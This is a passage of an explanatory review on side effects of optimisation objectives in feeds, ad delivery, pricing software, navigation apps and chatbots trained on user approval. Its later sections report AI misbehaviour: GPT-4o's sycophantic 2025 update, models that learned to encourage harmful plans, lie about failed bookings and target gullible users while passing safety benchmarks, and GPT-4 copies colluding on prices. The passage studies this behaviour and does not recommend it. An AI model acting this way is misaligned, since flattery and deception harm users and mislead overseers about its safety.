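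The researchers checked their main prediction with tweets from the 2023 audit of Twitter, using the anger of each tweet's author as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. This hardly tests the model, because likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would be positive even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones.

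The model also assumes that users know what a post is worth before they open it, although real headlines can deceive them.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* says the aim was to prioritise posts that inspire interactions, particularly conversations. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2021, company researchers found that publishers and political parties were "reorienting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism" because such posts drew the comments and reactions that brought success on Facebook (quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity*, 2021).

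Facebook's researchers wrote in a 2019 internal report that parties in the EU, Taiwan and India had complained that the News Feed change "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive content. He later said that junk science and disturbing news were what went viral, and that his staff had felt pressure to make bad content.

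These producers were describing their own behaviour, so their accounts are good evidence of the mechanism. They are weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because a party that runs negative posts has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. Facebook replied, correctly, that partisan divisions were much older than the platform, but this doesn't answer the claim that the change made parties more negative than they would otherwise have been.

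Other evidence on Facebook's 2018 algorithm change concerns how posts spread, not what producers wrote. In the first half of 2019, total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties' posts, although the Democrats posted more often, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers thought the change might be the cause but found it hard to be sure. In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, Shaw estimates that the 2018 update increased misinformation and polarization in the news people consumed. Shaw attributes this to closer networks of like-minded users, which could have had the same effect even if publishers had changed nothing.

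A better test would compare what the same publishers and parties posted on Facebook and on other platforms before and after the change. If only their Facebook posts became angrier, Facebook's ranking would be the likely cause. Later changes could also be studied. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) examined a period when Facebook ranked news lower, using data from 40 news organisations and 21 non-news pages.

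### Does ranking change the supply of posts?

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research has concentrated too much on whether a ranked feed persuades its readers. People who post also learn from the ranking what spreads, and this gradually changes what is available to read. This would explain how trials could find little effect on readers' beliefs while the information around them got worse. The article is a commentary and reports no new measurements.

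In response to Meta's 2020 election studies, the political scientist Kevin Munger similarly argued that the effect of audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. That claim also comes from a model. There is better evidence that individual users learn from audience feedback. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research in which people learned from likes to share attention-grabbing posts, even inaccurate ones, until sharing them became a habit. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, people also wrote fewer toxic posts.

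Producers can also make engagement a worse guide to what readers want. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues use game theory to show that producers of misinformation can exploit readers who aren't paying full attention, so those readers' clicks don't necessarily reveal their preferences. A platform that trains on those clicks would misjudge what readers want and pass that error on to other producers.

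The best evidence against a strong effect on supply comes from American politicians. Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026), in *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, analysed over 3.4 million tweets by congressional candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and January 6th drew much more engagement than those about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly discussed the issues voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive topics were no more likely to raise them. One reason is that the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate keeps tweeting about the same topic. Some of it remains, so Ramaswamy and Bailey suggest that candidates also hold back because they have to answer to voters.

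This is a serious problem for the idea that producers supply whatever gets engagement. But the study measured topics, while the complaints about Facebook concerned tone, and a candidate can discuss health care angrily. Candidates also need votes more than clicks, whereas a website that depends on advertising has less reason to pass up engagement.

The supply of content could change even if no individual producer changed how they post. Suppose half of all accounts post angrily and half calmly, and nobody changes style. If ranking helps the angry accounts gain followers, while some calm ones quit for lack of readers, the average post will become angrier. A study of how candidates choose their topics would not detect this, because the election calendar, not Twitter's ranking, largely determines who is a candidate.

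### Why trials on individual users miss the effect on producers

In an ordinary trial, the treated users and the control group choose from the same supply of posts. Let Z(π, S) be the average outcome when users have ranking π and the supply of posts is S. Call the platform's ranking π and the alternative π₀, and let S(π) and S(π₀) be the posts that producers would make if everyone had one or the other. The effect of using π for everyone is

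Z(π, S(π)) − Z(π₀, S(π₀))

but the trial measures

Z(π, S(π)) − Z(π₀, S(π))

People whom the trial moves to a chronological feed still read posts by producers who are competing for success in the ranked one. If 1 percent of users switch, 99 percent of a typical producer's audience still has the ranked feed, so the producer has almost no reason to change. The part of the effect that the trial misses is

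Z(π₀, S(π)) − Z(π₀, S(π₀))

In the 2023 audit of Twitter, for example, the share of hostile tweets was 3.1 percentage points higher in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. If giving everyone a chronological feed had gradually led people to write fewer hostile tweets, lowering the share in that feed by another 2.5 points (an invented figure), the full effect of ranking would have been 5.6 points. The full effect could also be smaller than the measured 3.1 points, because producers might respond to a chronological feed by posting more often and less carefully.

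Recruiting more users or running the trial for longer wouldn't capture the producers' response. Keeping groups of friends together in the trial can limit the interference that arises when treated users influence their friends, but it would not solve this problem unless each producer's audience was also mostly in one group. A platform could instead change the ranking for a whole country or language community, where most producers write for local readers, and compare what they post with what similar producers post elsewhere. There are few such communities, so the estimate would be imprecise, but it would include the producers' response.

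### What simulations of polarization assume

Because experiments on whole platforms are so difficult, researchers often simulate the loops. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe users, creators and the recommender with linked equations, in which each responds to what the others do. A user's state, such as a political opinion x, changes according to

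xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, yₜ)

where y is what the system recommends. Whether users polarize depends on f, which the modeller has to choose.

Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and the feed always shows users a post 0.1 more extreme than their own view. If each post moves them a tenth of the way towards it, someone who starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 60 posts. If people also drift a tenth of the way back towards their original opinion after each post, the same person never gets past 0.4. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and the simulation can't show which is right.

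*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) bases more of its simulation on data. The researchers first ran an experiment to measure how people choose from a ranked list of up to ten news articles. People clicked more on articles near the top and on articles that shared their politics, and those with extreme views were more likely to "highlight" what they had clicked on. The researchers then simulated 250 users who visited the list one after another. Each click gave an article one point, and a highlight added up to 100 more. Under full personalization, left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each had their own ranking, unaffected by the other groups' clicks.

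If extreme users highlight half of what they click on and moderates a tenth (invented figures), each click by an extreme user is worth 51 points on average, compared with 11 for a moderate. Extreme articles therefore rise to the top, where moderates are more likely to click on them. Personalization widens the gap between left and right by showing each side what its own members chose. Since the researchers define polarization as the difference between the average politics of the articles each side clicks on, the simulation was almost certain to show an increase.

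D'Ignazi and colleagues also tested the loop on hundreds of people, who used either a neutral ranking or one that combined strong personalization with a large reward for highlights. The second ranking led to more extreme and more polarized clicks. The researchers measured only clicks on a small website built for the study, and they say explicitly that they did not measure lasting changes in opinion.

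The simulation also doesn't fully model either of the loops described above, because its users never change their views and nobody writes new articles in response to the ranking. The researchers chose the reward of 100 points themselves, whereas X's weights in August 2026 made a reply worth ten likes. A simulation like this can show that a loop is possible and which quantities matter. It would be stronger evidence about real platforms if it correctly predicted, before a platform changed its ranking, how much users' clicks would change.

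## Side effects in advertising, pricing and route planning

Side effects of feeds are hard to study, partly because attitudes and moods are expensive to survey. Systems that deliver advertisements, set prices or plan routes have different objectives and effects that are easier to measure, such as who sees a job ad, how much a litre of petrol costs and how many cars use a street.

### Who sees a job ad

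Whenever Facebook has space for an ad, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The winner is the ad with the highest

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set a budget and let the platform bid for them. The auction formula doesn't include sex or race, but it can still favour one group, either because other advertisers bid more for the other group or because the platform expects the favoured group to click more.

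In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) describe running the same Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries, aimed at all adults. Facebook showed it 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest between the ages of 35 and 44, where men received 45 percent more showings. Yet women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it, at an average rate of 0.167 percent, compared with 0.131 percent for men. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap in showings to other advertisers bidding more to reach women.

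The campaign initially bid up to $0.20 per click. At the observed click rates, a thousand showings to women were worth about 33 cents, and a thousand to men about 26 cents. If other advertisers bid 40 cents per thousand showings to women and 25 cents per thousand to men (invented figures), the ad would win the auctions for men and lose those for women, even though women clicked on it more often.

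Facebook did recommend higher bids for reaching women, especially at the ages where the gap was large. Data from an online retailer suggested that this was because women who clicked on its ads were more likely to buy something. Lambrecht and Tucker also tested two other explanations. They found that women did not use Facebook less than men. To check whether the algorithm had learned local prejudice, they compared countries and found that the gap was no larger where women had less education or fewer jobs, but this check is weak because the World Bank had no data for many of the countries. Their evidence for the price explanation is indirect because they did not randomise anything.

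In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50 to test whether women cost more than men to reach. The audience was more than 55 percent male at the lowest budgets and less than 45 percent male at the highest, which is consistent with that explanation.

The team then kept the budget and target audience constant and varied the content of the ads. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white. Ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. All the job ads ran at the same time and faced the same competitors, so rival bids can't explain the difference. Among housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51 to 72 percent. Because Facebook doesn't report race, the team used North Carolina voter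 records to build an audience in which a recipient's location indicated their race.

The skew was there from the start of each run, which suggests that early clicks didn't cause it. To test this further, the team made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98 percent transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Across all American users, the audience was still about 60 percent male for the masculine images and about 45 percent male for the feminine ones. People couldn't have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

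These are side effects in the strict sense, because the system would gain just as much if the people likely to click were evenly divided between men and women. But the studies measured only who saw the ads, not whether fewer women applied for jobs as a result.

### Correcting the skew

In June 2022, Meta settled a US government case alleging discrimination in Facebook's housing ads. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. The department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

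The system raises or lowers an ad's bids while the ad is running, to bring its actual audience closer to its eligible audience. For each ad it calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

summed over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40 percent of the showings, the variance is 0.1, or 10 percent. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, the settlement requires a variance of 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of ads by sex and 81 percent by estimated race.

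The eligible share is a group's share of all the ads that people in the target audience saw in the previous month. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw twice as many ads, the system aims to give men two thirds of the showings.

An outside reviewer confirmed that Meta had met its targets, and Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system to job and credit ads. But the reviewer works from figures that Meta supplies. Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system independently in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch on the correction. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance by race was above 10 percent for the ad without the correction and below 10 percent for the ad with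 it.

That result is partly circular, because the team couldn't see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads. Still, the correction clearly changed who saw the ads. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the audience for a hair product ad without the correction, and 43 to 44 percent with the version the court required. When the team labelled the same ad as a job or credit ad, which brought it under the voluntary extension, the figure was 55 to 60 percent. The extension therefore seems much weaker than the required version, though the comparison covers one product and three audiences.

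The correction also reduced the ads' reach by an average of 9.8 percent for the same budget and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. The settlement allows this because it regulates only the proportions. It also counts showings rather than people, so an ad that a hundred men see once and one woman sees a hundred times would count as balanced. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the ad's budget instead, and reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

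The settlement also lets Meta choose which ads miss the target. Using political ads as a stand-in, the team calculated that 79 percent of all showings could go uncorrected if the exempt 19 percent were the largest ads. There is no evidence that Meta has chosen ads this way.

### Prices above the competitive level

An ad system treats other advertisers' bids as fixed, but pricing software can influence what its competitors do. Suppose two petrol stations each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns 10 if both prices are high and 6 if both are low. If only one is low, that station earns 14 and the other earns 2. Software that maximises each day's earnings separately will choose the low price, because it earns more whatever the other station does.

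Now suppose a station responds to its rival's price cut by charging the low price from the next day on. Over three days, undercutting it earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26, while keeping the price high earns 30. Software that looks ahead can therefore learn to keep its price high without any agreement between the owners.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that simple pricing algorithms learned to collude in simulations. The algorithms used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. They started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and were trained only to maximise their own profit. With two sellers, profits usually ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With four sellers, the figure was still 56 percent.

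High prices alone don't show that the algorithms had learned to respond to each other. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that algorithms may also get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too early. Calvano and colleagues tested for learned responses by forcing one algorithm to cut its price. The other cut its price too, which made the first cut unprofitable in most runs, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Most of the extra profit also disappeared when the algorithms gave little weight to the future. Both results suggest that they had learned to deter undercutting. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than a shop could practically run on real customers.

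The best field evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues didn't know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices. To separate the software's effect from each station's own reasons for buying it, they used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters. In the 2020 version of the paper, margins rose by about 9 percent on average at stations with local competitors, and didn't rise at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 percent if both adopted the software and not at all if only one did.

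Stations without competitors did not gain, so better demand prediction alone probably doesn't explain the gains elsewhere. Margins also took about a year to rise, which would fit gradual learning. However, the researchers couldn't see the software, and some stations may have changed their pricing for other reasons.

Language models can reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), copies of GPT-4 set prices in a similar simulated market, and prices rose above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions affected how far they rose. For example, prices were lower when the prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The models' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars, an idea they could have learned from their training text. With these systems,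 the profit objective may therefore not be the only cause of high prices.

The higher price is a means to the target rather than an ordinary side effect, because the seller earns more by charging customers more. Some of the harm is still a by-product. When someone goes without because they can't afford the higher price, the seller gains nothing from that, and would sell to them for less if it could still charge everyone else the higher price.

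### Faster routes and slower traffic

A navigation app normally recommends the fastest route for each driver, without counting the delay this adds for other drivers. Suppose 4,000 people drive into town every morning. The northern route crosses a bridge and then follows a wide road, while the southern route follows a wide road and then crosses another bridge. Each wide road takes 45 minutes however many cars use it, and each bridge takes one minute for every hundred cars. If the drivers split evenly, each bridge carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 65 minutes.

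An app then finds a side street that leads from the far end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one in two minutes. The first driver to use it takes 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 minutes. But every driver who takes it after that adds traffic to both bridges.

| App users, all on the side street | Their journey (min) | Other drivers (min) | Average (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 70 | 65.5 |
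| 2,000 | 62 | 75 | 68.5 |
| 3,000 | 72 | 80 | 74 |
| 4,000 | 82 | – | 82 |

This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's journey longer. App users always arrive before the other drivers, so everyone has a reason to install the app, and a researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that it saves time. Yet once everyone uses it, every journey takes 17 minutes longer than before, and 4,000 cars pass through a street that used to be quiet. No driver can save time by going back to a wide road, because that journey would take 85 minutes.

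Theorists measure this kind of loss with the "price of anarchy", which is the total travel time when all drivers choose their own routes divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is about 1.26. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) cites theoretical work linking widespread use of navigation apps to less efficient networks.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS records and routes from services including Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The share of drivers following the recommended routes ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as more drivers followed the routes, but in many cases the benefit shrank or reversed as the share kept rising. Simulated emissions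 in Rome were 9.1 percent higher when every driver used Bing Maps than when nobody did. In Milan, either Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 percent when every driver used it. Even TomTom's "eco" setting, which accounts for each car's fuel use, followed the general pattern because, like the other services, it plans one trip at a time.

In the simulations, traffic also moved towards highways and major roads, contrary to the popular picture of apps flooding side streets. These roads' share of emissions in Florence rose from 18 to 36 percent. An earlier simulation, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management Services* (2017), found the opposite, with drivers leaving a crowded freeway for smaller roads. Both simulations had to assume what drivers would do without an app, which may explain the difference. In the Italian study, those drivers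 took a slightly randomised version of the fastest route, while in the earlier one most stayed on the freeway.

*Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) describes residents who falsely reported road closures to the app Waze to keep its users out of their neighbourhoods. The paper notes that Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from people who don't use it but live with the traffic it sends. France issued a decree in August 2022 against encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads, though AlgorithmWatch, in *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, questions whether apps are to blame for the congestion there.

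Navigation apps can also help when roads are less busy. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), a simulation of Salt Lake City, estimated that users cut their travel time by 6.5 percent and their emissions by 1.7 percent. The simulation used traffic data from the Covid-19 pandemic. The reported savings are for users, who do better than other drivers even in the example above.

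The best field measurement comes from an experiment by Google Research in ten large American cities. For six months, Google Maps alternated between its normal routing and a version that steered some trips away from selected congested stretches of road, towards alternatives that took about as long. Whole cities switched from one day to the next, so the comparison included the effect on drivers who didn't use the app. Speeds on the selected stretches rose by about 2 percent, and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. Those figures don't cover the roads that received the diverted traffic. Google chose alternatives of a similar type, so it probably sent few cars into side streets.

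### How far the objective is to blame

The advertising studies have the most direct measurements, because the platform itself counts who saw each ad, but they provide less evidence of how much the objective contributes to the skew. Facebook's advertisers can choose to optimise for clicks or for as many viewers as possible. The ads with invisible images were set to maximise viewers and their audiences were still skewed, so optimising for clicks can't be the only cause. Running the same job ad with each goal would show how much of the skew comes from pursuing clicks, and any advertiser could afford to do it. Meta's correction can't show this, because it would reduce a skew whatever the cause.

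Researchers have shown in simulations that pricing algorithms that maximise long-term profit can produce high prices, and that most of the effect disappears when the algorithms ignore future profits. In the German study, researchers measured real margins but had to infer who used the software and what it had learned.

Google's experiment changed the objective in real traffic and showed that planning each trip separately leaves some roads slower than they need to be. It included no days without the app, so it can't show whether navigation apps make traffic better or worse overall.

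## Side effects of training chatbots on user approval

Developers train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers. People often like hearing that they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The training could also leave users lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot or worse at judging their own behaviour, and ratings of individual answers do not measure these effects.

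### How approval enters the objective

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

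Approval ratings can come from paid raters or from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that user feedback costs the company nothing and fits its interest in keeping customers satisfied. User feedback is also easier to exploit, because a user's messages may reveal what that user wants to hear, while a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

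A small example shows how the weights matter. Someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9 (all invented figures). If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the rewards are

frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the frank answer as long as w is below one third. If w starts at 0.2, training still favours the frank answer after one change that adds 0.08. Two such changes raise w to 0.36, and training then favours the flattering answer. A company that tested each change separately would approve both.

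### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI thinks something similar happened when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

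The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

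OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI launched the model anyway, giving more weight to the test and A/B results than to the testers' impressions.

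The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The thumbs-up clicks were also a training signal. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, it will tend to score better on a test that counts approval, unless users tire of the flattery before the test ends.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help if people come to regret the flattery. But as with feeds, optimising for long-term satisfaction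 could also reward a system for changing its users, for example by making them more dependent on it.

The flattery was a proxy failure, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage it. It was probably also a means to the target, because users rewarded it. Any rash decisions people made as a result were side effects, and OpenAI published no measurements of them. Its explanation of the cause is also provisional. OpenAI could measure how much the new signal contributed by training the same update without it and comparing the two models, but its account includes no such comparison.

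### Models that single out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues tested how far training on user feedback could change a chatbot's behaviour. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered four situations, and in each the simulated users rewarded something harmful.

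In the therapy conversations, people said they badly wanted to do something destructive and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported them. The model learned to encourage violence, drug use and theft. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. When users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed out of their sight, it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip.

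In the fourth situation, simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who did it were given a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but of the four, only this one clearly resembles Russell's mechanism, because the model earned more approval by changing what users did. The therapy and political models only had to tell users what they already wanted to hear.

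The team then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only a few users were "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful answers, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

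Even a small group of gameable users can influence training. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouraging a harmful plan gains one point from each of them and loses one from anybody else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points per user on average. A model that can tell the two groups apart and encourages only the gameable users gains 0.02 points per user and loses nothing elsewhere, so no other part of the reward discourages the behaviour. The risk therefore depends less on how many people are susceptible than on whether the model can identify them from their messages.

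Two remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. It improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some situations. In the booking conversations, however, it stopped the model from lying but taught it to steer people away from booking, which is harder to notice. Even without any remedy, models trained on user feedback often scored about as well on the public tests as they had before, and there was no difference in scores when 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation.

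The harmful answers served the training target because they earned approval. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to identify susceptible users if their feedback rewards harm, but not how many real users give such feedback or whether any company's chatbot has learned to exploit them. The same behaviour appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the team tried to reward results over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful, so the study provides little evidence about slower forms of influence.

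### What flattering answers do to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 deployed models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

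That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose posts on which the human verdict was unfavourable. Individual readers would also side with some of these people, though the finding held up when the team used crowd workers' judgements as the baseline. A third set contained 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 percent, counting only answers that took an explicit position. The median model took one on only 1,432 of the statements, so a typical model openly endorsed about a tenth of the set.

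The team ran three randomised experiments to find out whether such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had ruled against them, and read an answer that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Participants then rated their views on scales from 1 to 7.

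| Dispute | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, varying the answer's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, varying its stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The table shows the sycophantic group's average minus the other group's. All the differences were statistically significant. The effects were smallest for people's own disputes, perhaps because they already knew too much about those for one conversation to change their views much. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving answer, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after an approving one. It made no significant difference whether the answer sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants believed a person had written it.

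In the live chats, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher and were 13 percent more willing to return to it. The same answers made them less willing to apologise, which is direct evidence of the link that makes a side effect of approval training possible. But the experiments didn't train a model on these ratings, so they can't show how much of the sycophancy in deployed models comes from approval training. Some could come from the text that models learn from before anyone rates their answers.

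The results also do not show how much harm the flattery did by itself. The researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Criticism may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without any advice, which would explain part of the difference. The ratings also measure people's intentions just after the conversation, not what they later did.

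Users may like a sycophantic answer partly because it makes them feel they are in the right, in which case that feeling helps the chatbot win approval and isn't purely a side effect. A user's failure to apologise to a friend afterwards is more clearly a side effect, because the chatbot's rating doesn't depend on whether the two make up. Some of the harm falls on the friend, who never used the chatbot.

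### Loneliness and dependence

A chatbot that is always available and agreeable might relieve loneliness or take the place of other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

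By the end of the trial, participants were slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Both changes were about 0.02 points, on scales of four or five points. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so something else, such as the holidays, could have caused these changes.

People assigned to the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, 42 percent more than people assigned to text. Yet at the same amount of daily use, they were 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on it, on a scale from 1 to 5, and slightly less lonely. This counts against the idea that a more engaging chatbot must create more dependence. However, the analysis held daily use constant, even though the voice had increased it. If longer use makes people more dependent, the full effect of the voice would be less favourable than this estimate.

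People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the team adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone going through a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and see friends less.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that participants felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session over one week, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group, and the analysis covered only people who completed all seven days. The trial was too short to detect whether sessions that make someone feel better that evening could still leave them with fewer friends a year later.

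Neither study changed what a chatbot was trained to maximise. Any effect on loneliness lay outside the training objective, but Fang and colleagues only altered a deployed model's instructions, so they can't tell whether training on approval contributed. Dependence is harder to classify because dependent users come back more often. It would be a side effect if the chatbot was trained only on ratings of single answers, but would serve the objective if the chatbot was trained to increase use. A company could test whether training on approval affects loneliness and dependence by randomly assigning users to models trained with different weights on approval, then surveying them over several months.

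### Training for persuasion

Chatbots can also be trained for targets other than approval, such as persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how well 19 language models, some of which the team had trained to persuade, changed people's minds on 707 political issues. The three experiments included 76,977 participants, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

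Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by as much as 27 percent. Both had more effect than using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual. They worked by getting the models to use more information in the conversation, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

Accuracy was not part of the persuasion target, so its decline could be a side effect, but the false claims could also be helping the model persuade. A model that packs an answer with facts may run out of reliable ones and add false claims that don't make the answer more persuasive. Or the false claims may be more convincing than the true ones. To test this, researchers could give people messages with the same number of claims and vary only how many are true. If accuracy made no difference to persuasion, a developer could correct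 the errors without making the model less persuasive.

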